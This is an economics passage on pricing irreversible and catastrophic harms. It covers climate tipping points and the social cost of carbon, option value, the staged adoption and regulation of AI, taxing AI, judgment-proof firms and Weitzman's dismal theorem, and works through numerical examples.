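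In *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg derive a tax proportional to the marginal hazard, which is how much one more ton of emissions adds to the chance of catastrophe. Wiskich finds that when the temperature threshold is unknown, the tax should fall as a share of output as warming approaches its peak, partly because people learn that tipping has not occurred. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lemoine and Traeger's rising tax. As in the factory example, the extra charge is for going beyond levels already tested, and the world does less of that once temperatures stop reaching new highs.

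The best tax prices in the risk of crossing the threshold but usually doesn't eliminate it, because doing so would cost too much. If the threshold is crossed, the government has to set a new tax that suits the new state. No tax can then restore a lake with a loss rate of 0.5 or less.

### What tipping points add to the price of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, added up over the future and usually expressed in dollars. It is the natural rate for a corrective carbon tax. Several groups of economists have estimated how much tipping points add to it.

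Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013), in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change*, extended William Nordhaus's DICE model of the economy and climate to include a tipping event that can occur at an uncertain time and a level of risk aversion they consider realistic. The resulting carbon taxes were much higher than in models without uncertainty. A 2019 version by Cai and Lontzek also included ordinary fluctuations in economic growth. A summary by the investment company Mirova, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, gives a range of $59 to $99 per ton of carbon for 2005, compared with an official American figure of $51. Per ton of carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.67 times as much as the carbon in it, the range is about $16 to $27, compared with $14.

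These figures combine economic risk with climate risk, so tipping points account for only part of the increase. The team's working paper, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, also finds that the social cost of carbon varies a great deal as events unfold. A government following the model would have to keep revising its tax, much like the lake's regulator.

Estimates have varied widely. Undark (2016) reported on a study that included several tipping points and put the average cost at $116 per ton, when the US government was using $36. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist who was not involved in the study, warned that nobody had yet narrowed down what crossing each tipping point would cost.

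Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, tried to bring this research together. They found 52 papers on the economics of tipping points, but many represented a tipping point by an arbitrary change, such as a sudden fall in world output, and only 21 had a basis in geophysics. From these 21, they rebuilt the models of eight tipping points and connected them in one larger model. They ran it 10,000 times with random values for the uncertain quantities, with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in 2020, and measured the difference in welfare.

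Together, the tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 per ton of carbon dioxide, an increase of 24.5 per cent.

| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane escaping from the seabed | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost releasing carbon | +8.4% |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
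| A more variable Indian monsoon | +1.3% |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Slowing of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective ice and snow | −1.7% |

When Dietz and colleagues also varied their main assumptions, the expected increase in the social cost of carbon was about 43 per cent, and the cost at least doubled in about one run in ten. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many tipping points, and Titton finds that this uncertainty adds between 12 and 50 per cent to the social cost of carbon compared with knowing the scenario.

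The 24.5 per cent figure is limited evidence about irreversible harm, for two reasons. Dietz and colleagues use "tipping point" broadly, to include gradual and reversible changes as well as abrupt ones, and the permafrost in their model thaws gradually. They also take future emissions from fixed scenarios, so the figure applies to the price of a ton along a given path. We can't infer from it whether charging that price would keep the world from crossing any particular threshold.

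### The quarrel over damages

The Atlantic figure depends heavily on which effects researchers include. The ocean's circulation carries heat northward, so slowing it would cool Europe and reduce damage from warming there, which lowers the social cost of carbon. But the circulation also carries carbon into the deep ocean. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake*, simulated a weaker circulation in a detailed climate model and added the result to the economic model that Dietz and colleagues had built. The ocean took up less carbon, more stayed in the air, and the social cost of carbon rose by 0.5 to 1.63 per cent, roughly offsetting the earlier reduction. The economic model still leaves out changes in rainfall and sea level from a weaker circulation.

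In 2022, Keen, Lenton and colleagues criticised the 2021 paper's whole approach in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. In the 2021 paper, tipping points reduce world consumption by about 1 per cent at 3°C of warming and 1.4 per cent at 6°C. The Earth was last 6°C warmer some 40 million years ago, and Keen and colleagues found it inconceivable that destroying the main parts of today's climate would reduce consumption so little. They also objected to the formula for harm to things without a market price, such as health and ecosystems. It assumed that damage grows with the square of warming, and its creators had calibrated it to a single point, a 2 per cent loss at 2.5°C. Under that formula, the loss becomes total only at 17.7°C. If the 2 per cent loss occurred at 0.5°C instead, which Keen and colleagues thought was right for the mid-1990s,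 the loss would become total at about 3.5°C.

In their reply (2022), Dietz and colleagues pointed out that the 1.4 per cent is the extra loss from tipping points, on top of much larger losses from warming itself. They had left the disputed formula out of most of their analysis. And the 2 per cent came from American spending on the environment, so moving it to 0.5°C would treat all that spending as a response to climate change.

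Dietz and colleagues are right on these points, but they also agree that their estimates are probably too low. Their Amazon model, for example, counts only the carbon released by dying trees. The largest uncertainty is whether warming reduces output once or slows its growth year after year. If warming affects only growth, the social cost of carbon is thousands of dollars, and tipping points add 87 per cent to it. Dietz and colleagues say that recent evidence does not support that extreme, but their main estimate already takes a middle position between the two assumptions.

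Leaving out ordinary harms can affect the social cost of carbon more than leaving out tipping points. *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (Jacobo, 2026) reports that when researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography included harm to the ocean, the figure rose from $51 to $97 per ton. The 24.5 per cent increase for tipping points is therefore better read as a low estimate of one correction to an incomplete total. It still supports the reply to the critics of corrective taxes, because it shows that economists can include a risk of tipping in a price. Whether they can price an outcome that destroys most of what people value is a harder question, which comes up again with one-time catastrophes.

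*Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) searched for the best simple tax rule, combined with transfers of money between generations. Letting the tax rate depend on carbon intensity and tipping as well as cumulative emissions brought only a limited extra gain. This result depends on how the model represents the climate and the economy, but it suggests that getting the general level of the tax right may matter more than tying it closely to tipping.

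### When nobody can impose the tax

These models usually assume a single policymaker who can tax everyone. Countries have no such authority above them, so they have to cooperate voluntarily to avoid crossing a shared threshold. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this kind of cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could contribute to a common effort, and all of them lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. When they knew that the threshold was 150, most groups contributed enough to avoid the loss. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

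A simpler game shows why. Ten people can buy tokens at $1 each, and each person loses $50 if the group buys too few. If the group needs exactly 150 and the other nine have bought 15 each, the tenth can avoid a $50 loss by spending $15. Everyone is in the same position, so nobody wants to buy fewer.

If the required number is equally likely to be anything between 100 and 200, each token after the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. A token costs $1, and that reduction is worth 50 cents to the buyer and $5 to the whole group. Everyone would be better off if the group bought 200 tokens, but each person gains by buying fewer.

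Narrowing the range changes the incentive. If the required number lies within a range of 20, a token in that range lowers the chance of loss by five points and is worth $2.50 to its buyer. The incentive switches at a range of 50. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in their 2014 experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*. Groups often avoided the threshold when its location was nearly certain, and almost always crossed it when the uncertainty was large. Better science can therefore help people cooperate, but perhaps only if it narrows the range enough.

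Tavoni and Iris (2016) argue that expectations and reference points are crucial for cooperation when a threshold's location is so uncertain. A target such as 200 tokens could give the group a reference point. But the last tokens would still be worth less than $1 to the people buying them, so the group would depend on trust or on a penalty for those who fell short.

If the group could tax itself, a corrective subsidy would solve part of this problem. Once the group has 100 tokens, each additional token is worth $4.50 to the other nine people, and a subsidy of that amount makes buying worthwhile. But if nobody has bought any, a single token can't reach even the lowest possible threshold, so the subsidy is zero, as it was for the first household to move into industry.

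## Deciding whether to wait before a step that cannot be undone

The players buying tokens had to act before anyone knew where the threshold was, though people can often wait until they know more. Waiting means giving up whatever the step would have earned in the meantime, but it lets them avoid a step they would regret, which matters most when the step cannot be undone. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". A corrective tax that leaves out option value can be too low even if it covers all the expected harm.

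### A pesticide that might poison the soil

Suppose a developer has a new pesticide ready to sell. It would earn the developer $10 million this year and $20 million later. But there is a 30 per cent chance that it stays in the soil permanently once farmers have used it. If it does, the developer would lose the later sales, and other people would suffer $50 million of lasting harm. A year of tests on a sealed plot would show whether the pesticide stays in the soil.

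Selling now is worth $9 million to society: $10 million, plus a 70 per cent chance of $20 million, less a 30 per cent chance of $50 million in harm. Waiting gives up the first $10 million, but the developer then sells only if the tests come back clean. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of $20 million, worth $14 million, so waiting is better for society.

An official who forgot that the tests would provide new information would instead sell now, which is worth $9 million. Without that information, selling next year would lose $1 million on average, so the only alternative would seem to be never selling, which is worth nothing.

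Two papers identified this mistake. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that could be developed now or later but never restored. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk for its own sake.

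In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) calculates option value over two periods. It is the expected value of the best second-period choice made with new information, minus the expected value of the best one made on averages alone. It is never negative, because someone who gets new information can always ignore it. For the pesticide, the expected value is $14 million with the information and zero without it, so the option value is $14 million.

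Fisher also argues that this quantity is the same as the option value in the theory of business investment, which is the gain from being able to postpone a project. The two are the same only if acting now would be a mistake even with no news to wait for. Here, being able to postpone raises the best available result from $9 million to $14 million. The gain is therefore $5 million rather than $14 million, and the difference affects the size of the charge.

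### Charging for the lost option

The developer expects to earn $24 million by selling now, because others would bear the harm. The obvious corrective tax is $15 million, the expected harm. Whether it works depends on how much the developer would earn by waiting. A developer with a secure patent could sell next year if the tests were clean, for an expected $14 million. A developer with rivals close behind might lose the whole market by waiting and earn nothing.

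| Charge for selling now | Left from selling now | If waiting keeps the market | If waiting loses the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $24 million | Sells now | Sells now |
| $15 million | $9 million | Waits | Sells now |
| $20 million | $4 million | Waits | Sells now |
| $29 million | −$5 million | Waits | Waits |

If the developer has a patent, the ordinary tax is right, because the developer bears the loss of the option and the tax has to cover only the expected harm. Without a patent, selling now also destroys a $14 million opportunity that would have gone to whoever sold the pesticide later. The tax should include that loss because it falls on other people, and adding it to the $15 million expected harm gives $29 million. Adding only the $5 million gain from being allowed to postpone would give $20 million, which is too little.

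Unlike a ban, the $29 million charge could still allow the developer to sell now. If this year's sales were worth $16 million instead of $10 million, selling now would be worth $15 million to society, more than waiting, and the developer would pay the charge and sell. The $15 million tax therefore failed because it covered only part of the cost that selling now would impose on other people.

Rivals must face the same charge, or one of them will sell immediately and the option to wait will be gone anyway. The developer must also be able to pay the charge. When the news arrives, the charge must change to zero if the pesticide is safe and to $50 million if it isn't.

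### When learning is no reason to wait

Under the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Deferring sale of the pesticide costs $10 million, and perfect tests avoid $15 million of expected harm, so society should wait. If the chance of harm were below 20 per cent, the tests would avoid less than $10 million of expected harm and society should sell now.

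Waiting also makes sense only if the tests catch a harmful pesticide at least two times in three. If they caught it only half the time, waiting would be worth $6.5 million, less than selling now. Even if the tests were perfect, selling now would be better than waiting if a clean-up could prevent the lasting harm more than one time in three.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If people could learn about the pesticide only after farmers used it, no one would learn anything by waiting a year, and society would lose the $9 million from selling now.

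The argument is also weaker when the question is how much to do rather than whether to do it. Hanemann (1989) warns in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need modifying in that case. Suppose a reservoir can absorb either 50 or 150 tons of waste over two years, with equal probability, and losing it would be too harmful to risk. A factory that will never learn which limit applies releases 25 tons each year. If it will learn after the first year, it can safely release more than 25 tons in that year, because it may have an extra 100 tons of capacity in the second. If its benefit grows with the square root of each year's release, the best amount for the first year is 34 tons, so the prospect of learning makes it less cautious even though the harm is irreversible.

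*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for extra caution holds more widely than economists had recognised. But that case fails when people are very unwilling to accept a lower standard of living at one time for a higher one at another.

Spending to prevent harm can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use, and Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that firms facing such costs have a reason to delay. Suppose a town can spend $10 million on a treatment works that would prevent $25 million of harm if a pollutant is harmful, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. Building now is worth $2.5 million on average. If the town will learn next year whether the pollutant is harmful, and a year's delay would add only $2 million of harm if it is, waiting is worth $6.5 million on average. If a year's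 delay would make the harm unavoidable, the town should build now. An official therefore has to compare the possible loss from acting too early with the possible loss from acting too late.

### Adopting a technology one industry at a time

Economists have recently applied these ideas to technologies whose dangers become known over time, mostly with AI in mind. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that any industry can adopt and that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, each industry using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. People learn about the danger only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

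In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is for the industries with the least potential harm to adopt the new technology first, and for the others to follow as the risk falls. The whole process takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

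Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so in their model faster improvement calls for slower adoption. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement favours faster adoption instead.

A corrective tax can achieve the best path in this model if each industry has its own rate. Each year, an industry using the technology pays for the chance that disaster strikes that year and leaves it unable to switch back. Suppose an industry in that position would do damage worth three times its output each year, a third of which its owners would bear. The chance of disaster in the first year is 1 per cent, and in the illustration half of the industries using the technology then cannot switch back. With interest at 4 per cent and improvement of 2.6 per cent, the future damage to others is worth about 143 times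 the industry's output, so the first year's tax is 71 per cent of output. With improvement of 3.8 per cent, the damage is worth 1,000 times output and the tax is five times output.

The 60-year figure therefore depends on a gap of only 0.2 percentage points between the interest rate and the rate of improvement. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that nobody knows the true values with any confidence.

The tax does not need to include the value of the lost option, because one firm controls each industry and can adopt later without losing its market, like the pesticide developer with a patent. If firms fear losing the market to a rival, the same tax would be too low.

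A single tax rate for all industries can slow adoption but cannot change the order in which they adopt. That matters if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could make money for the platforms while damaging democracy. For such cases they propose a regulatory sandbox, which in their model lets low-risk industries adopt freely and keeps the others out until a set date. They prove that when firms bear less than the full damage, some sandbox is always better than no regulation.

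### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. He considers both adoption that people can fully reverse and adoption that they can't reverse at all.

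Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period but also does damage of 30 if the technology is harmful. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt it in the first period.

| Chance that it is harmful | If nobody will learn anything | If people learn by using it and can stop | If people learn by using it but cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | 58% |
| 35% | None | All | 46% |
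| 40% | None | All | None |

When people can stop, even a pessimist should adopt everywhere for one period. With a 40 per cent chance of harm, the first period loses 2 on average, but it reveals the truth, and the second period is then worth 6. When people can't stop, learning makes an optimist more cautious and a mild pessimist less so. (The last column follows from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 working paper. The formula he prints there would give 67, 43 and 25 per cent instead, but under those payoffs each of these choices is worth less than the one in the table.)

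Gans also considers learning in a laboratory, without public use. There, learning never speeds up adoption, and it can delay irreversible adoption. In the version published in 2025, he again concludes that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the journal's website, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Drugs and building materials are easier to test beforehand.

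His case for faster adoption relies heavily on the assumption that adoption in a tenth of the economy reveals only a tenth as much as adoption throughout it. Suppose only use on real farms could reveal whether the pesticide was harmful. If the chance of finding out equalled the share of farms using it, the best plan would be to sell to five farms in six, which would be worth $9.4 million. If a trial on one farm in ten always revealed whether the pesticide was harmful, it would be worth $13.5 million, nearly as much as perfect tests on a sealed plot. So harms that appear only in use may justify a small trial rather than a fast launch, unless they depend on widespread use, as the effects of misinformation might.

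Gans also recommends funding alternative designs that the market neglects. A regulator who discovers that the leading design is harmful can do little if people have nothing else to switch to. Alternatives may make adoption easier to reverse, although they won't reveal the harm sooner.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Firms often know more about their technology than regulators do. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), a firm learns privately as it develops a technology. Development is irreversible because nobody can unlearn how to build it. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will discover or how soon, and wants a rule that does as well as possible in the worst case.

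Under the best rule, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more for each step of development, and may not go past a hard limit. The firm is keener on development than the regulator, so whenever the firm decides to stop because of bad news, the regulator would want it to stop too. A charge on each step could make the firm stop when carrying on would be better. The limit stops a firm that is just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would not.

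A flat tax can fail badly in that situation. Suppose each unit of development earns a firm $1 million if the technology is safe and costs it $1 million if not. If the technology is unsafe, other people also lose $0.1 million times the square of the number of units. A firm that is 60 per cent sure of safety expects to earn $0.2 million from every unit, so it never stops on its own. At 100 units, the expected loss to society is $380 million. A tax of $0.3 million a unit would stop this firm, but not one that was 70 per cent sure. Any flat tax below $1 million lets a sufficiently confident firm continue indefinitely, and a tax above $1 million would stop development even if the technology were certain to be safe.

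For these numbers, with everyone initially 60 per cent sure of safety, Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula gives a fee of $1 million and a limit of five units. They add that a charge rising steeply enough with each unit would also protect the regulator, so their result counts against flat taxes, not charges in general. The limit also stops a firm that has good reason to be confident, so they let it rise or fall as the regulator's own evidence changes. Their rule guards against every way firms might learn, so a regulator who knew how firms learn might do better with a different one.

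*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose scale can grow but never shrink, and which people learn about both by using it and by waiting. The rule that does best in the worst case is now a speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose itself given the evidence so far, and charges nothing below the cap. For the pesticide, the cap would be zero this year, then either zero or full sales once the test results were in.

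The firm will go more slowly than the cap allows only if it knows something that makes caution worthwhile, and society then does at least as well. The speed limit is also the only one of these worst-case rules that a regulator will always want to keep, so it doesn't depend on a binding promise. The proof assumes a finite number of possible scales. The same result holds if slower growth also gives people time to find remedies. Someone still has to set and enforce the cap, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate.

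### What waiting costs

Society gives up $10 million by waiting for the pesticide tests, and this loss grows with the delay. Suppose the later $20 million comes from two more years of sales at $10 million each, after which a better product arrives. If the tests took two years, waiting would leave only a 70 per cent chance of one year's sales, with an expected value of $7 million. Selling now would then be better, even though the tests would still be perfect and the harm still irreversible. A regulator who imposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will learn from it and by when.

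Delay can also do permanent harm. Someone who dies before a new medicine reaches the market loses as much as someone killed by an unsafe medicine. Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves this out because it has a single household that lives forever and can make up for a late start. In reality, people who go without during a 40-year rollout may not live to benefit from it.

Regulation can discourage innovation even before it takes effect. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. He also argues that there is already good evidence for AI's benefits, while many of its harms remain uncertain. That is a fair reason to count the lost benefits in full, but waiting is also valuable because the harms are uncertain.

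In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems until people could be confident that those systems were safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in May 2026, say this now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But whether a pause was worthwhile in 2023 depended on the risks as people could judge them then, and on what a pause would have taught them. Similarly, waiting for the pesticide tests is the right decision even though the pesticide turns out to be safe seven times in ten.

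## Checking whether anyone can be charged for a one-time catastrophe

A government could charge the pesticide developer $15 million, the expected harm, when the pesticide goes on sale, or $50 million later if the pesticide stays in the soil. A rich developer would treat the two charges alike, because a 30 per cent chance of paying $50 million also costs $15 million on average. A developer with only $20 million is judgement-proof, meaning it could not pay the full $50 million. It would much prefer the later charge, which would cost it only $6 million on average.

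A government can charge for a catastrophe in two ways. It can charge for the risk in advance, which requires measuring the risk before any harm occurs, or it can impose liability afterward, which requires a solvent defendant and a working court. If the catastrophe can happen only once, the government may be unable to do either.

### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Since the firm can lose only $10 billion, it expects to pay $10 million a year, a hundredth of the expected harm.

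Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this distorts two decisions. First, the firm may run a plant that it ought to close. If the plant earns $300 million a year, the firm keeps it open, although society loses $700 million a year on average. Second, the firm takes too little care. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and L is the harm. A risk-neutral firm instead minimizes x + p(x)y, where y is its assets. If y is small enough, it spends nothing on care.

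Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million a year, but how much the firm saves depends on how the government charges it.

| What the firm pays for | Average yearly payment without the measure | With the measure | Saving to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm it causes, up to its assets | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Harm it causes by neglecting the measure, up to its assets | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
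| Its own measured risk, in advance | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| The industry's average risk, in advance | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

The second row is the negligence rule, under which a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Shavell found that it gives poor firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability (the first row), but no reason to close a plant that is too dangerous even when run carefully. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money, and *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) also disputes the usual ranking. The ranking hardly matters for a catastrophe, because neither rule gives the firm more than a fiftieth of the right incentive.

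The charge in the third row gives the firm the full incentive without requiring it to have $1,000 billion. The firm needs to earn $1 billion a year to pay the charge, and if it can't, it should probably close. But somebody has to know that the firm's risk is 0.1 per cent and notice when it falls to 0.05 per cent. Otherwise the government is left with the charge in the fourth row, which may close some plants but makes none of them safer.

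### Setting a rate without a record

The government in the soot example could correct a wrong rate after a year, but for a rare catastrophe it would have almost no evidence to correct the rate with. If the firm's yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century without an accident. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. The right charge is $1 billion a year in the first case and $100 million in the second. Yet an official who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would still give the higher one a 48 per cent chance after a hundred years without an accident. It would take about 3,000 such years to rule out a risk of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. And if the accident would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no accident in it, however large the risk was.

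Engineers can sometimes estimate the risk of a catastrophe better by studying smaller failures. If a cooling pump fails once in 50 years and its backup fails one time in 20 when needed, both will fail together about once in 1,000 years. This estimate needs only a few decades of records, but it assumes that the failures are independent. If a single flood could disable both pumps, the estimate could be far too low.

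Some harms from AI are much easier to measure than others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists the difficulties of measuring the main ones.

| Harm | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Use of electricity and water | Utilities meter it, but separating AI from other computing is hard, and the harm depends on local supplies |
| Lost jobs | AI may replace workers or make them more productive, and ordinary productivity growth looks similar |
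| False information | The harm is spread thinly, and few losses can be traced to a particular output |
| Loss of privacy | It is hard to value, and may stay hidden until someone misuses the data |
| Cyberattacks | Nobody knows in advance which abilities attackers will use |
| Catastrophe | The abilities of future systems, the probability and the expected harm are all speculative |

A government could instead tax something it can measure, such as the computing used to train a model. But like a tax on the soot factory's goods, this would give developers no reason to take more care. Faivre and Cen add that firms would restructure to stay just below any threshold. They also consider lower taxes for systems that do well in safety tests. This would reward care more directly, but they warn that developers might learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk much. A tax on unusually high profits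 would be easier to collect, but they note that it doesn't price any particular harm.

Faivre and Cen still favour carefully targeted AI taxes, partly because taxes can raise money for oversight and for people who bear the costs. Their paper is much more persuasive on electricity and water than on catastrophe. One limit they describe is that firms may treat a tax as the price of continuing. This worries them most where compensation can't undo the harm, and they give unsafe AI development as an example.

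### The dismal theorem

The expected harm from a catastrophe may not be a usable number. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor people might be then, because an extra dollar is worth more to the poor.

Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. In Weitzman's model, an extra unit of future consumption is worth C^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, which he considers plausible, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. To gain one extra unit in the future, people should give up an amount today equal to the average of C^−η over all possible futures, discounted for time.

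If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve of known width, this average is finite. Extreme losses are so rare that they add little to it, even though a dollar would be worth a great deal to the people who suffered them.

But nobody knows the width of the curve. Suppose people estimate it from n observations, after first giving each possible width s a weight proportional to s^−k. Allowing for every possible width turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. Far from the middle, the probability of a loss falls only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the loss raised to the power n + k.

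If n + k is 10, a future in which consumption has halved twenty times is about 1,000 times less likely than one in which it has halved ten times, but an extra dollar there is worth about a million times as much. At forty halvings, the probability is lower by another factor of 1,000 and the value of a dollar is higher by another factor of a trillion. The average value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite. More data makes n larger, so it takes more halvings before the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls, but no finite amount of data prevents this.

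After ten halvings, people would have a thousandth of today's consumption and would presumably be dead. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption, below which people die, and derives it from the value they place on staying alive, which he calls λ. A λ of 100 means that someone would want about a tenth of a year's consumption to accept a 0.1 per cent risk of death. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1 per cent of today's consumption when λ is 100 and 0.1 per cent when it is 1,000.

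With a floor, the average is finite, but by the dismal theorem it grows without limit as λ grows, for any given amount of data. Weitzman thinks λ might be about 100 for an individual life. It is presumably much larger for civilisation, but nobody knows how much.

Suppose the world consumes $100 trillion a year and an activity has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation. The tax should be about $10 trillion a year if λ is 100, and about $100 trillion if λ is 1,000. Either tax would close almost any business, so the government doesn't need to know which λ is right at this level of risk, but it does for smaller risks. An activity worth $1 trillion a year should go ahead if its annual risk is below 0.01 per cent when λ is 100, but only if the risk is below 0.001 per cent when λ is 1,000.

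Weitzman's own example was the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He drew on 22 studies for his estimates of a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. Warming might also release carbon from permafrost and other natural stores. In the standard formula, warming is 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. Raising g by only 0.067 to allow for these releases increases 7°C of warming to 11.5°C, and 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain".

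### How far the theorem reaches

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that condition, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with one chance in 10^1,000,000 of destroying the Earth. Nobody would, so Nordhaus thinks a catastrophe should count as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Pindyck agrees in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, and shows that once the value of a dollar has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

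This deals with the infinity, but Weitzman had already removed it with the floor. He was concerned that the answer depends heavily on where economists put the limit, and neither reply establishes where it should be.

Nordhaus also argued that a fat tail may not be fat enough to make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. Suppose each further halving of consumption is eight times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Each halving then adds half as much to the expected value as the previous one, so the total is finite. If each halving were only four times less likely, each would add the same amount and the total would be infinite.

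Nordhaus tested this on ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Across all the disasters, each further halving of output made a fall about 19 times rarer. Among the 30 largest, using periods of 5 to 25 years, each halving made a fall only about 5 times rarer, or 3.7 times if the estimate is lowered by one standard error. So the total is finite on his best estimates, but not by a comfortable margin. Nordhaus reports a wider margin because he puts the danger line at a risk aversion of 4 when his measure of the tail is 3. With the measure as he defines and estimates it, the line is at 3. These countries could also trade with the rest of the world and receive its help, which would not be true in a catastrophe that struck everywhere.

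Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. He also objected to how Weitzman had combined the 22 studies. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that the chance of extreme warming would still be disturbing if it were really 2 per cent instead of 5. A limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm, because nobody knows how bad life would be at 12°C. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails* points out that the oceans warm very slowly and that the most extreme warming would take especially long to arrive. That might give people time to respond, which they would not have in an accident at a plant.

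Nordhaus's most useful point for a corrective tax is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. An asteroid that nobody can deflect doesn't affect the right tax on any activity, because no activity adds to the harm it would do. The theorem therefore doesn't show that pricing must fail. But when an activity does add to the chance of losing nearly everything, the right price depends on the unobserved tail of the probability distribution and on how much avoiding that loss is worth, which nobody has measured.

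### Collecting before the disaster

Several proposals try to make the firm pay while it still exists. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does harm that its developer can pay for and the case shows that the developer was also risking a disaster too large to insure. The added damages would charge the developer for that risk.

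Suppose the $10 billion firm also has a lesser accident every two years on average, from causes that could also lead to the catastrophe. If courts added $2 billion to the damages each time, the firm would expect to pay an extra $1 billion a year, which is the right amount. If lesser accidents happened only once in 20 years, the extra damages would have to be $20 billion, twice what the firm is worth. The scheme can therefore give the full incentive only if lesser accidents are at least 100 times as common as the catastrophe.

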